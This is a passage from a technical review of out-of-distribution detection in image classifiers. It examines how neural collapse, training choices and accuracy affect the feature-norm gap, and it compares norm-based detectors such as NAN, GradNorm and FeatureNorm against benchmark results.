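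Their results also suggest that the networks were some way from full collapse. The features of ten fully collapsed classes would vary in only nine dimensions, but the best-performing projections for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 kept 130 dimensions when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100 and 250 when they came from SVHN, although performance changed little beyond a certain number. On ImageNet, the projection score alone reached an average AUROC of 91.5% in one vision transformer, 71.9% in a ResNet-50 and 60.1% in DeiT, a transformer trained partly to imitate another network. Ben Ammar and colleagues suggest that DeiT's training may have hindered its collapse. According to *BootOOD*, several later methods train networks to place real or artificial unfamiliar examples in directions orthogonal to the class means, which suggests that ordinary training does not reliably produce this orthogonality.

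### Changing the degree of collapse

A norm gap can occur without collapse onto class weights, since the SimCLR networks described earlier had a gap but no class weights. Collapse could still enlarge the gap in classifiers. An experiment could test this by varying how collapsed the networks are and measuring the feature norms of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The closest recent experiments measure how well networks detect unfamiliar inputs instead of measuring feature norms.

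In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on eight unfamiliar datasets. Across the layers of VGG17, a convolutional network, more collapse correlated with better detection (a correlation of 0.77). Layers also differ in depth and in what they represent, so the correlation alone doesn't show that collapse caused the better detection.

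A more direct test added two extra layers, called a projector, before the classifier. In one network the projector's weights were fixed in a simplex, and in the other they trained as usual. Collapse was measured as the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, so a lower value means more collapse. The fixed projector lowered this value from 0.498 to 0.393, and average FPR95 fell from 74.0% to 65.1%. This supports the view that collapse helps detection, but not the view that it does so through length, because the fixed projector's output always had a length of 1 and the classifier could use only its direction.

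The relation had exceptions in the same paper:

| Network | Spread within classes (lower is more collapsed) | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG17, fixed projector with two layers | 0.393 | 65.1% |
| VGG17, fixed projector with one layer | 0.375 | 87.4% |
| VGG17, wider fixed projector | 0.320 | 69.7% |
| ViT-Tiny, ordinary | 2.467 | 90.2% |
| ViT-Tiny, with the full method | 2.748 | 83.2% |

Both alternative VGG17 projectors produced tighter classes than the standard one but were worse at detecting unfamiliar images. In the small vision transformer, the method improved detection although the classes became slightly looser. Detection was also poor throughout, compared with the FPR95 of 95% that accepting inputs at random would give.

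*Unpacking Softmax* (2025) varied the training temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax. Training at a high temperature brought the features of unfamiliar inputs closer to orthogonal to the class means and improved detection with NECO. This doesn't isolate the effect of collapse, because a network trained at a higher temperature needs larger logits to reach the same confidence, which could change the feature norms directly.

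Tighter clusters can also make detection worse. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without centre loss, which tightens the classes. Centre loss improved classification but lowered average AUROC from 94.8% to 93.7%. The drop is small, and the detector had been trained on some SVHN images, while the test included others. The detector also scaled every feature vector to length 1, so this experiment doesn't test the norm gap either. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues more generally that the compression that helps classification can make a detector miss simple geometric structures.

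Zhang and Xiang's earlier experiments with centre loss are more informative about length. Adding centre loss to cross-entropy made the norm alone a better detector of unfamiliar inputs in their CIFAR-100 networks. This could happen without the gap growing, because if familiar norms vary less, they overlap less with unfamiliar ones even when both averages stay the same.

Collapse could plausibly shorten unfamiliar vectors as well. Harun and colleagues note that collapsed layers have lower-rank weights, and Kang, Setlur and colleagues attribute the shrinking signal to low-rank weights. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) also argues that low-rank filtering makes unfamiliar features drift towards the origin. On this view, cross-entropy and weight decay produce both the simplex and the length of familiar features, while the filtering keeps unfamiliar features short. Collapse would then mostly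 accompany the norm gap, and would help to cause it only by lowering the rank of the layers. A gradual contribution from collapse fits the evidence better than a sudden one, since Liu and Qin found useful norms in an ImageNet network that had not fully collapsed.

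## How do training length, weight decay and accuracy change the norm gap?

A network has no norm gap at the start of training. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) shows the gap forming in a small nine-layer convolutional network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes and tested on all ten. The network had no biases in its final layer. One version had the usual 128 features, and another had only two so that the feature space could be plotted. In both versions, test images from the six known classes and the four unknown ones had similar average norms at first. As training went on, the norms of the known classes grew much more than those of the unknown classes, and the class weights grew too.

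The team also measured how well the 128-feature network separated known from unknown classes throughout training. The maximum logit did noticeably better than MSP, and the norm alone did "remarkably well". They show these results only as curves, but for a better-trained network on the same task they report an AUROC of 93.6% with the maximum logit and 90.1% with MSP. However, Zhang and Xiang found the norm alone barely better than chance in a CIFAR-100 network trained with cross-entropy.

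Vaze and colleagues attribute the gap to two opposite effects of the cross-entropy loss. Longer feature vectors lower the loss for images that the network classifies confidently, as in the first three-class example, but shorter ones lower it for hard images that the network may misclassify. A strong classifier would therefore move the features of most familiar images away from the origin but keep those of hard images close to it. The network would probably classify images from new classes with low confidence too, so their feature vectors should also be short.

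### When a longer vector lowers the loss

Their argument can be made exact by fixing the direction of a feature vector and changing only its norm, r. Let a_j be the dot product of class weight w_j with a vector of length 1 in that direction. Without biases, the logit for class j is r a_j, and the loss for an image of class c is

L(r) = −r a_c + log Σⱼ exp(r a_j)

Its derivative with respect to the norm is

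dL/dr = Σⱼ p_j a_j − a_c

The sum is an average of the a_j, weighted by the network's predicted probabilities. Lengthening the vector lowers the loss if a_c is above this average and raises the loss if a_c is below it. The table applies this to the earlier example of three class weights of length 1, 120 degrees apart.

| Angle to the correct class weight | Angle to the nearest wrong one | Loss at norm 0 | Loss at norm 2 | Loss at norm 10 | Best norm |
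|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 120° | 1.10 | 0.095 | 0.0000006 | As long as possible |
| 50° | 70° | 1.10 | 0.46 | 0.048 | As long as possible |
| 80° | 40° | 1.10 | 1.48 | 5.93 | 0.37 |
| 120° | 0° | 1.10 | 3.09 | 15.0 | 0 |

At norm 2, the network gives the image at 50 degrees a probability of only 0.63 for the correct class, but a longer vector still lowers the loss. This is true of every correctly classified image, because the largest a_j cannot be below a weighted average of them all. A shorter vector lowers the loss only for misclassified training images. Late in training, a network may misclassify hardly any of its training images, so little of this pull towards the origin remains.

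The argument works better for a group of images that the network cannot tell apart. Suppose 90% of the images whose features point towards class 1 belong to that class, and the rest are split equally between the other two. Their average loss is lowest at a norm of 1.9, where the predicted probability of class 1 is 0.9. If only 60% belong to class 1, the best norm is 0.7. Cross-entropy is therefore lowest at the norm where the predicted probability equals the network's accuracy on such images.

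This fits Vaze and colleagues' separate argument about calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, it is right 90% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.9. With unlimited data, minimising cross-entropy produces a calibrated classifier, so they expect more accurate networks to be better calibrated and better at recognising new classes by their low confidence. But calibration concerns familiar images, so a perfectly calibrated network could still be confident about a new class.

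Training can also turn a feature vector instead of shortening it. With only two features, the class weights point in all directions around the origin, so turning away from one wrong class means turning towards another. With 128 features, the network could place a hard image at right angles to all the wrong class weights without shortening its vector. Images from unknown classes still had shorter vectors in the 128-feature network, which suggests that shortening happens even when the network has alternatives. But the curves don't separate easy known images from hard ones, so they don't directly test the claim about hard images.

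### Shrinking features and weight decay

Vaze and colleagues saw features grow despite a weight decay of 0.0001. They also plotted the norms of features and class weights at several other weight decay strengths, but gave no numerical results and did not discuss the differences.

But Park and colleagues saw the gap persist while weight decay lowered norms overall, so it doesn't require familiar features to grow. Familiar features may shrink less than unfamiliar ones.

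A simplified model shows how the same loss can produce either result. Suppose training adds a penalty of (λ/2)r² to the loss, which acts on the feature norm directly. The norm then settles where the two forces balance:

−dL/dr = λr

In the three-class example, with λ = 0.01 and a feature vector that points at the correct class, this happens at a norm of about 3.0. A vector that starts at norm 10 shrinks to that value, and one that starts at norm 1 grows to it. A vector that the loss does not affect shrinks to zero. Familiar features can therefore grow or shrink, and the gap arises because the loss counteracts the penalty on them. Real weight decay acts on weights that all images share, so unfamiliar features will not usually shrink to zero.

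Weight decay can change the size of the gap without changing how well the norm detects unfamiliar images. If it halved every feature norm, the difference between the familiar and unfamiliar averages would also halve, but the images would keep the same ranking, so the norm's AUROC would stay the same.

*Effects of Common Regularization Techniques on Open-Set Recognition* (Rabin, Davis and colleagues, 2024) measured how weight decay, label smoothing, MixUp and CutMix affected the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Label smoothing moves some of the target probability from the correct class to the others. MixUp blends two training images and their labels, while CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and mixes the labels. The team trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs (passes through the training set) and used CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar dataset.

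| Technique | Sum of squared weights | Closed-set accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35,539 | 93.0% | 65% |
| Weight decay | 1,431 | 94.8% | 88% |
| Label smoothing | 26,618 | 93.2% | 80% |
| MixUp | 39,057 | 95.3% | 83% |
| CutMix | 39,630 | 95.3% | 89% |

Weight decay removed 96% of the squared weight and raised AUROC by 23 points. CutMix improved detection just as much with slightly larger weights than the baseline, so better detection does not require small weights. The detector scored each image by its distance from the nearest class mean, not by its norm, so the results show that these techniques separated the features better. They do not show that the norm gap widened.

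### From 64% to 85% accuracy

Vaze and colleagues' best-known result is that more accurate classifiers tend to be better at detecting new classes. They improved a small network step by step on TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones. The score is the maximum logit in every row except the first.

| Training | Closed-set accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
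| 100 epochs, scored with MSP | 64.3% | 68.9% |
| Same network, scored with the maximum logit | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 200 epochs, with a smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Stronger random changes to the training images | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| 600 epochs | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Gradual increase in the learning rate at the start | 82.5% | 78.4% |
| Label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| Five networks combined | 85.3% | 84.0% |

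The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.93. Earlier researchers underestimated ordinary classifiers partly because they trained them too briefly. The usual published AUROC for MSP on this task, 57.7%, came from networks trained for only 30 epochs.

A correlation of 0.93 is weaker evidence than it seems, because most steps keep the earlier improvements, and any two measures that rise along the way will correlate strongly. Detection also did not improve in proportion to accuracy. Moving to 200 epochs and a better schedule added 13.4 points of accuracy and 5.2 of AUROC, while label smoothing added 1.7 points of accuracy and 4.6 of AUROC.

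Detection improved greatly with label smoothing, even though the loss no longer rewarded unlimited growth in the norm. This does not fit easily with the growth account. In the three-class example, when a tenth of the target probability is spread evenly over the classes, the loss is lowest at a norm of 2.2, even for a perfectly aligned vector, because a longer vector would make the network too confident.

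### Does accuracy cause better detection?

Other correlations from Vaze and colleagues don't establish why accuracy and AUROC rise together. The correlation was 0.95 across five small benchmarks and three training methods, but an easier dataset can raise both measures. Across different network designs on ImageNet, it was 0.88 for new classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both kinds of new classes, though these networks also differ in size.

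A larger network may be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs even when it is no more accurate. In a single run by Rabin and colleagues, a ResNet-101 had a higher AUROC than the much smaller ResNet-18 (70% against 65%), although it was slightly less accurate on CIFAR-10 (92.1% against 93.0%). Label smoothing in their experiments raised AUROC by 15 points but accuracy by only 0.2 points, so training choices can evidently improve the features with little change in accuracy.

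Accuracy does have one direct effect on detection. A detector based on confidence gives low scores to many misclassified familiar images, which makes them hard to distinguish from unfamiliar ones. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured this in 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. With MSP, AUROC averaged 90.7% when they compared unfamiliar images with correctly classified familiar ones, but only 67.7% when they used misclassified familiar ones. A network's overall AUROC is the average of its two figures, weighted by the shares of familiar images it classifies correctly and incorrectly. With these averages, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% would add 2.3 points of AUROC, even if the network's scores for unfamiliar images did not change.

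If the two figures differed by a similar amount for the TinyImageNet network, this effect would explain about half of its gain between 100 and 600 epochs. The feature norm should show the same effect wherever misclassified images have short vectors, as in the networks of Draganov and colleagues. But the effect depends on the score. Krumpl and colleagues found that GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers, had an AUROC of 89.7% for both groups of familiar images.

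Accuracy and detection can also be linked without the norm. Berti, Pasquale and Natale (2026), in *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition*, tested two models that classify videos from one or five examples per class. One of them, SAFSAR, uses cosine similarities as logits, which ignore vector length, yet its accuracy and AUROC had correlations of at least 0.97 across five datasets. These correlations again compare easy datasets with hard ones. On one dataset of human movements, with five examples per class, the other, STRM, was more accurate than SAFSAR (95.1% against 91.6%) but much worse at detection (74.7% against 91.4%). Part of that difference may come from the scores, since the team used MSP for STRM and the maximum logit for SAFSAR.

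Changing the norms can also change accuracy. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) studied losses that use the feature norm to separate known classes from known unknowns. On ImageNet, when some known classes looked like the known unknowns, these losses also shortened the features of those classes, and a class's accuracy came to depend roughly linearly on its feature norm.

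### Where the correlation breaks down

Vaze and colleagues noticed that the trend became less clear at very high accuracy. They suggested that AUROC might be too close to its maximum to show a pattern, or that the relation itself might weaken. Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 networks that had the same architecture and training dataset but different training methods, testing each with 21 detectors on eight unfamiliar datasets. Their results support the second explanation. Detection rose with accuracy up to the standard ResNet-50's 76.2%, with a rank correlation of 0.38, and declined slightly above that level, with a correlation of −0.08.

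The rising part comes mostly from adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to fool them and lose accuracy as a result. It may therefore reflect adversarial training more than accuracy in general. Among the more accurate networks, the training method mattered far more than small differences in accuracy. A network trained with AugMix, which combines several altered versions of each image, had 77.6% accuracy and an average AUROC of 89.7%. MixUp gave almost the same accuracy, 77.5%, but an AUROC of 84.1%. CutMix was more accurate than either, at 78.6%, but had an AUROC of 79.7%.

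Krumpl and colleagues found that MixUp, CutMix and one modern training recipe compress the features and narrow the range of maximum logits, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Detection worsened most for methods that depend on the size of particular activations. In the CIFAR-10 results from Rabin and colleagues, MixUp and CutMix greatly improved detection, but the comparison was with a network that had no regularisation, on a much smaller dataset and with a distance-based score. The two results may not conflict, since a technique that helps a poorly regularised network can still harm a well-regularised one.

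A ResNet-50 is no longer a large model, but a preliminary test by Krumpl and colleagues on vision transformers supported their main findings. Earlier, *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) found that scores sensitive to the feature norm still did well on large benchmarks. According to Krumpl and colleagues, that study also reported a negative correlation between accuracy and detection performance at large scale, but for a narrow set of models and in the context of training on example outliers.

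## Which detectors score by feature norm, and how well do they work?

The simplest norm-based detector rejects an input if the L1 norm of its features is too small. Three published detectors combine this norm with another quantity. Park and colleagues divide it by the number of active units to get the negative-aware norm (NAN). *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) multiplies it by a measure of confidence to get GradNorm. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (Liu and Qin) adds it to a measure of direction. All three methods are post-hoc, meaning they use an already trained network without changing its weights.

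### Three formulas

NAN is meant to capture the inactive units that the L1 norm misses. Park and colleagues divide the norm by ‖h‖₀, the number of units with a positive activation:

NAN(h) = ‖h‖₁ / ‖h‖₀

For ReLU features, this is the average value of the active units.

| Feature vector | L1 norm | Active units | NAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2) | 12 | 6 | 2 |
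| (3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The first two vectors have the same L1 norm, but the first has three times the NAN because its activity is concentrated in two units. The third vector is the closest to the origin, yet its NAN is higher than the second's. NAN therefore doesn't measure distance from the origin, so a detector based on it can accept an input with a short feature vector.

Dividing by the number of active units helps if familiar images activate fewer units than unfamiliar ones, as Park and colleagues measured. Dietterich and Guyer counted more activations on known images than on novel ones at every threshold except the very lowest. But NAN counts every activation above zero, so the two results are compatible if unfamiliar images activate many units weakly while familiar images activate fewer units strongly.

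GradNorm comes from a gradient. Huang, Geng and Li take the Kullback–Leibler divergence between an even split over the K classes and the network's softmax output p:

D = −log K − (1/K) Σⱼ log p_j

The derivative of D with respect to the logit of class j is p_j − 1/K. That logit is the dot product of the class weights with h, so the derivative with respect to the i-th weight of class j is (p_j − 1/K) h_i. GradNorm is the sum of the absolute values of all these derivatives, and the sum splits into two factors:

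GradNorm(h) = Σᵢ Σⱼ |h_i| |p_j − 1/K| = ‖h‖₁ × Σⱼ |p_j − 1/K|

The first factor is the L1 norm of the features. The second is the L1 distance between the softmax output and an even split across the K classes, which ranges from 0 to 2(1 − 1/K). If only one class has a probability above 1/K, this distance equals 2(MSP − 1/K), so it ranks such inputs as MSP does.

The norm has no upper limit, so GradNorm continues to distinguish long vectors after MSP has saturated. If the first axis in the earlier three-class example points towards class 1, a vector in that direction has equal L1 and L2 norms. Vectors in that direction with norms of 2, 10 and 20 then have GradNorm scores of 2.3, 13.3 and 26.7, while MSP is practically 1 for both of the longer vectors.

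Liu and Qin's score for an input with predicted class c is

cos(w_c, h − μ_G) × ‖w_c‖ + α‖h‖₁

where μ_G is the average training feature. The first term is high when the centred feature vector points along the weight vector of the predicted class. It ignores the length of the centred vector, so the second term has to supply any information about length. Liu and Qin chose α from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1, using images of random noise as stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs. This gave 0.001 for ImageNet and 0.01 for CIFAR-10.

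All three scores take little compute. NAN takes one sum and one count over the features. It needs no labels, class weights, stored training images or tuning, so it also works on networks trained without classes. GradNorm's factored formula avoids a backward pass through the network. For a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the formula uses two sums over 3,048 numbers in total instead of a gradient with about two million entries. Liu and Qin's score takes one dot product and one sum. On CIFAR-10, they measured 0.54 milliseconds per image for their detector, 0.53 for MSP and 1.95 for KNN, which measures the distance from an input's features to their k-th nearest neighbour among stored training features.

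### How much comes from the norm alone

Each paper includes an ablation, a test that removes part of the method to see what that part contributes. The figures are AUROCs averaged over several unfamiliar datasets, and the datasets differ from paper to paper.

| Score | Network | L1 norm alone | Score without the norm | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAN | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 58.0% | – | 92.3% |
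| NAN | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92.4% | – | 94.9% |
| GradNorm | ResNetv2-101, ImageNet | 74.7% | 81.7% | 86.3% |
| Liu and Qin | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 78.9% | 84.4% | 88.6% |

In the first row, the L1 norm was barely better than chance, but dividing it by the number of active units made it a strong detector, cutting FPR95 from 95.2% to 31.6%. This can happen when unfamiliar images activate more units but with a lower average value, so the two differences cancel in the L1 norm. Suppose a familiar image has 400 active units with an average value of 0.6, and an unfamiliar one has 800 with an average of 0.3. Both have an L1 norm of 240, but their NANs are 0.6 and 0.3.

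A score of 58% is unusually low for an ImageNet classifier. Park and colleagues trained this network with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls the features of images from the same class together, and fitted the class weights afterwards. The norm alone reached 74.7% and 78.9% in the other two papers' ImageNet networks. The ablation shows that the sparsity term can improve detection where the norm alone fails. It does not show how much the term would add in an ordinary ImageNet classifier, or whether the count of active units would do just as well without the norm.

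The CIFAR-10 network did use ordinary cross-entropy. Its feature norm was already a good detector, and adding the sparsity term raised AUROC by 2.5 points and cut FPR95 from 43.0% to 30.1%. Park and colleagues also varied the width of the last hidden layer in CIFAR-10 networks from 8 to 4,096 units. NAN tended to improve with wider layers and was less sensitive to width than the plain L1 norm.

GradNorm works better with both factors than with either alone. The norm alone had an FPR95 of 71.0% and the confidence factor alone 73.2%, while their product had 54.7%. The confidence factor had the higher AUROC of the two, and multiplying it by the norm added 4.7 points. When Huang, Geng and Li lowered the softmax temperature to 1/16, GradNorm's AUROC fell to 74.7%, the same as for the norm alone. Dividing the logits by such a small number makes almost every prediction near certain, so the confidence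 factor is nearly constant and the score ranks images almost entirely by the norm.

In Liu and Qin's ImageNet network, adding the norm to the direction term improved detection on all five unfamiliar datasets, so the two terms evidently make different mistakes. The norm was usually the weaker signal. On OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs, the norm alone had an AUROC of 78.5%, the direction term alone 90.5%, and the two together 93.0%. On SSB-hard, which contains new classes close to those of ImageNet, the norm did slightly better than the direction term (68.8% against 66.8%), and the two together reached 73.9%.

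The gain varied between networks. The DenseNet figures come from the paper's supplement and are averages over two networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100. Swin v2 is a transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image.

| Network | Direction term alone | With the L1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 87.9% | 88.9% |
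| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 84.4% | 88.6% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| Swin v2, ImageNet | 78.9% | 81.0% |

Using the norm never noticeably hurt detection in these networks, partly because α can be small enough to make the norm irrelevant. It helped most in two of the networks where direction was least reliable.

Both GradNorm and Liu and Qin's detector worked best with the L1 norm. In GradNorm, switching to the L2 norm of the gradient lowered AUROC from 86.3% to 79.0%. The feature norm may not explain this whole drop, because the gradient's norm is the product of a feature norm and a confidence factor, and the switch changes both. Liu and Qin changed only the norm term, so their test is a better comparison of feature norms. On NINCO, their detector's AUROC was 83.5% with the L1 norm, 81.4% with the L2 norm and 80.2% with the largest single activation, which was no better than leaving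 the term out. Many modest activations therefore seem to carry information that a few large ones do not.

### Results on shared benchmarks

A new detector usually looks good in the paper that introduces it, so an independent comparison is more informative. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested about 40 methods on common datasets in *OpenOOD v1.5*, with separate validation images for tuning. They included GradNorm but not the other two scores, which appeared later. The table gives AUROC on near and far shifts, using a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K and ResNet-18s for the other datasets.

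| Training data | MSP, near / far | Energy score, near / far | GradNorm, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% / 90.7% | 87.6% / 91.2% | 54.9% / 57.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% / 77.8% | 80.9% / 79.8% | 70.1% / 69.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% / 90.1% | 82.5% / 90.9% | 72.8% / 84.3% |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.0% / 85.2% | 75.9% / 89.5% | 73.0% / 90.3% |

GradNorm beat the two simpler scores only on far shifts from ImageNet-1K, the kind of test on which Huang, Geng and Li had mainly developed it. Even there it was well behind ASH (95.7%), which removes the smaller activations and enlarges the rest before computing the energy score. The weakness is clearer in FPR95. On far shifts from ImageNet-200, *RankOOD* (2025) lists 66.5% for GradNorm and 35.4% for MSP.

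The failure on CIFAR-10 must come from the norm. With ten classes and a confident network, GradNorm's second factor ranks most images almost as MSP does, so by itself it should perform about as well as MSP. Multiplying it by the norm lowered AUROC by more than 30 points. The norm can easily outweigh this factor, which hardly varies among confident predictions. The factor is 1.6 for an image with a top probability of 0.9 and nine equal remaining probabilities, and 1.8 for a completely certain prediction. The less certain image therefore gets the same score if its feature vector is one eighth longer.

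Yet Huang, Geng and Li had reported an average AUROC of 93.1% for GradNorm on CIFAR-10, higher than any of their baselines. They used a ResNet-20, which has far fewer weights than a ResNet-18 despite its name. Results for three networks trained on CIFAR-10 show how much depends on this choice:

| Network | House numbers (SVHN) | Textures | Scenes (Places365) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, from Huang, Geng and Li | 96.7% | 90.8% | 85.2% |
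| DenseNet, from Liu and Qin | 95.9% | 83.1% | 83.2% |
| ResNet-18, from OpenOOD | 53.9% | 52.1% | 60.5% |

Architecture cannot fully explain the difference, because Park and colleagues also used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, and their plain L1 norm reached 92.4%. The two teams trained their networks separately and used partly different unfamiliar datasets, but the datasets alone are unlikely to account for so large a difference. Details of training probably matter too, as they did for the ResNet-50s that Krumpl and colleagues compared. A good result for the norm in one network is therefore weak evidence that it will work well in another, even if the two have the same name and training data.

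The number of classes does not predict how well these detectors work either. In the OpenOOD results, GradNorm looks relatively better as the number of classes grows. Zhu and He (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on Subspace Projection of High-Dimensional Features*, found the opposite with the L2 norm. The norm alone gave AUROCs of about 95% to 97% for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, but only 77% to 79% on CIFAR-100. Their classifier was not an ordinary one, because its training loss pulled each class towards a fixed centre. Some of their unfamiliar images also came from resized datasets that Zhang and colleagues exclude because visible artefacts make them too easy to detect.

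Liu and Qin evaluated their detector on the OpenOOD datasets against 13 others, which allows a direct comparison with GradNorm:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.8% | 81.6% |
| KNN | 92.2% | 82.6% |
| GradNorm | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| Scale | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Liu and Qin | 90.5% | 88.6% |

Scale multiplies all the activations by a factor that depends on the largest ones, then computes the energy score. Scale was the best detector on ImageNet and KNN was the best on CIFAR-10, but each did much worse on the other benchmark. Liu and Qin's detector was among the top three on both. Its norm term contributed little on CIFAR-10, but without that term the detector would have ranked seventh on ImageNet.

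The norm alone worked fairly well in this ImageNet network, with an AUROC of 78.9%, less than three points below MSP. GradNorm, which multiplies the norm by confidence, was less than two points above MSP. Liu and Qin gained more by adding the norm to a measure of direction. An added term with an adjustable weight can also be given less weight when the norm is unreliable, whereas GradNorm always gives the norm its full effect.

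GradNorm does better on some transformers. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* compared detectors on convolutional networks trained from scratch and on a fine-tuned vision transformer, using small-image datasets such as CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Under strong shifts, scores based on the geometry of the features were best for the convolutional networks, while GradNorm was consistently competitive on the transformer. The study used measures that also penalise confident misclassifications of familiar images, so its rankings can't be compared directly with those based on AUROC. It concludes that a network's learned features largely determine which detector works.

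### Combining the norm with distances

NAN's clearest weakness is on textures. In Park and colleagues' ImageNet network, NAN was the best single score on photographs of plants and animals (96.9%) and on two datasets of scenes (92.8% and 91.5%), but it reached only 88.1% on close-up images of textures. SSD, a version of the Mahalanobis method that clusters training features without using labels, reached 97.0% on the texture images. Park and colleagues explain that NAN is a form of confidence, and a classifier can be overconfident about images far from its training data. A distance score can still detect such an image because its features are unlike any in the training set.

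To combine the two kinds of score, they divide the distance by NAN. If two images are both at a distance of 10 from the training features, but one has a NAN of 2 and the other a NAN of 1, their adjusted distances are 5 and 10. The image with weaker average activation then counts as less familiar. They also tried ReAct, which cuts every activation above a threshold down to that threshold. The results are averages over the four unfamiliar ImageNet datasets:

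| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| KNN | 90.3% | 44.4% |
| SSD | 91.0% | 42.9% |
| NAN | 92.3% | 31.6% |
| NAN and KNN | 93.0% | 29.3% |
| NAN and SSD | 93.4% | 27.5% |
| NAN, ReAct and SSD | 94.6% | 24.6% |

The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, where NAN raised KNN's average AUROC from 95.5% to 95.8% and SSD's from 94.3% to 95.7%. NAN was more useful when each network was trained on a single class without labels. In that setting, NAN alone averaged 93.7% on CIFAR-10, KNN alone averaged 92.1%, and the two combined averaged 94.3%.

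The plain L1 norm can improve a distance score too. KNN scales every feature vector to length 1 before it measures distances, which discards the norm. When Liu and Qin added a weighted L1 norm back to KNN's score in their ImageNet network, average AUROC rose from 82.4% to 86.4%. They reported the best result from four weights, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

*Mahalanobis++* (2025) improves the Mahalanobis method by removing the norm, scaling all feature vectors to the same length. This lowered FPR95 on near shifts from ImageNet by 9.6 points on average across many networks, and from 59.6% to 41.7% in one large convolutional network, a ConvNeXt pre-trained on a bigger version of ImageNet. This is compatible with the previous result because the Mahalanobis method, like the density estimator described earlier, can reject a vector for being unusually *long*, whereas a separate norm term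 counts only shortness as a sign of unfamiliarity.

The negative-aware norm (NAN) plays a different role in object detection, where a high value can mean that a region contains something that looks like an object, whether or not its class is familiar. An open-set detector should find objects of unknown classes as well as known ones. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) reports that classifier confidence suppressed the background well but missed unknown objects, whereas NAN responded more strongly to those objects but also to edges and small fragments of background. The proposed system uses both.

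## At which layer should the norm be measured?

GradNorm, NAN, and Liu and Qin's detector all use the features that feed the final layer. Yu and colleagues compared norms from every block of a network. In their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the norm from the last block separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones poorly, but the norm from the block before it did much better. They therefore designed a norm that works at any depth and a way to choose the depth without using any unfamiliar images.

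### FeatureNorm and the jigsaw test

A block is a repeated unit of a network. Yu and colleagues treat each convolutional layer and its activation function as one block in a VGG network. In a ResNet or a MobileNet (a compact design for phones), a block is a few layers with a skip connection, which adds the block's input to its layers' output. Each block outputs M grids called channels, each of which records how strongly one learned filter responds at every position in the image.

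Their measure, FeatureNorm, sets negative values to zero, takes the L2 norm of each channel and averages over the channels:

a_m = √(Σ max(z_m(w, h), 0)²)

FeatureNorm = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_M) / M

Here z_m(w, h) is the value of channel m at position (w, h), and the sum is over all positions. If a block has two channels with values (3, 4, −2, 0) and (1, −1, −5, 0), the channel norms are 5 and 1, so FeatureNorm is 3.

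To choose a block, the team makes stand-ins for unfamiliar images by cutting each training image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the nine pieces. The jigsaw keeps most of the colours, edges and textures but no longer shows a whole object. For every block, they divide the FeatureNorm of the original image by that of its jigsaw, then average over the training images. This average is the NormRatio, and the detector uses the block with the largest NormRatio. The ratios below are invented to show the calculation.

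| Block | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | NormRatio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 4 (last) | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1.15 |

Block 1 responds slightly more to the jigsaws, as an edge detector might, because the cuts add edges. Block 3 responds 40% more strongly to the originals, so the method would choose it over the last block.

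NormRatio doesn't account for how much norms vary from image to image. A block with a ratio of 1.4 could therefore separate the groups less well than a block with a ratio of 1.2 and less scattered norms. But in the networks that Yu and colleagues examined, the block with the largest NormRatio also gave the best detection. The method also picked the same block in all five training runs of each CIFAR-10 network.

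### Results in six networks

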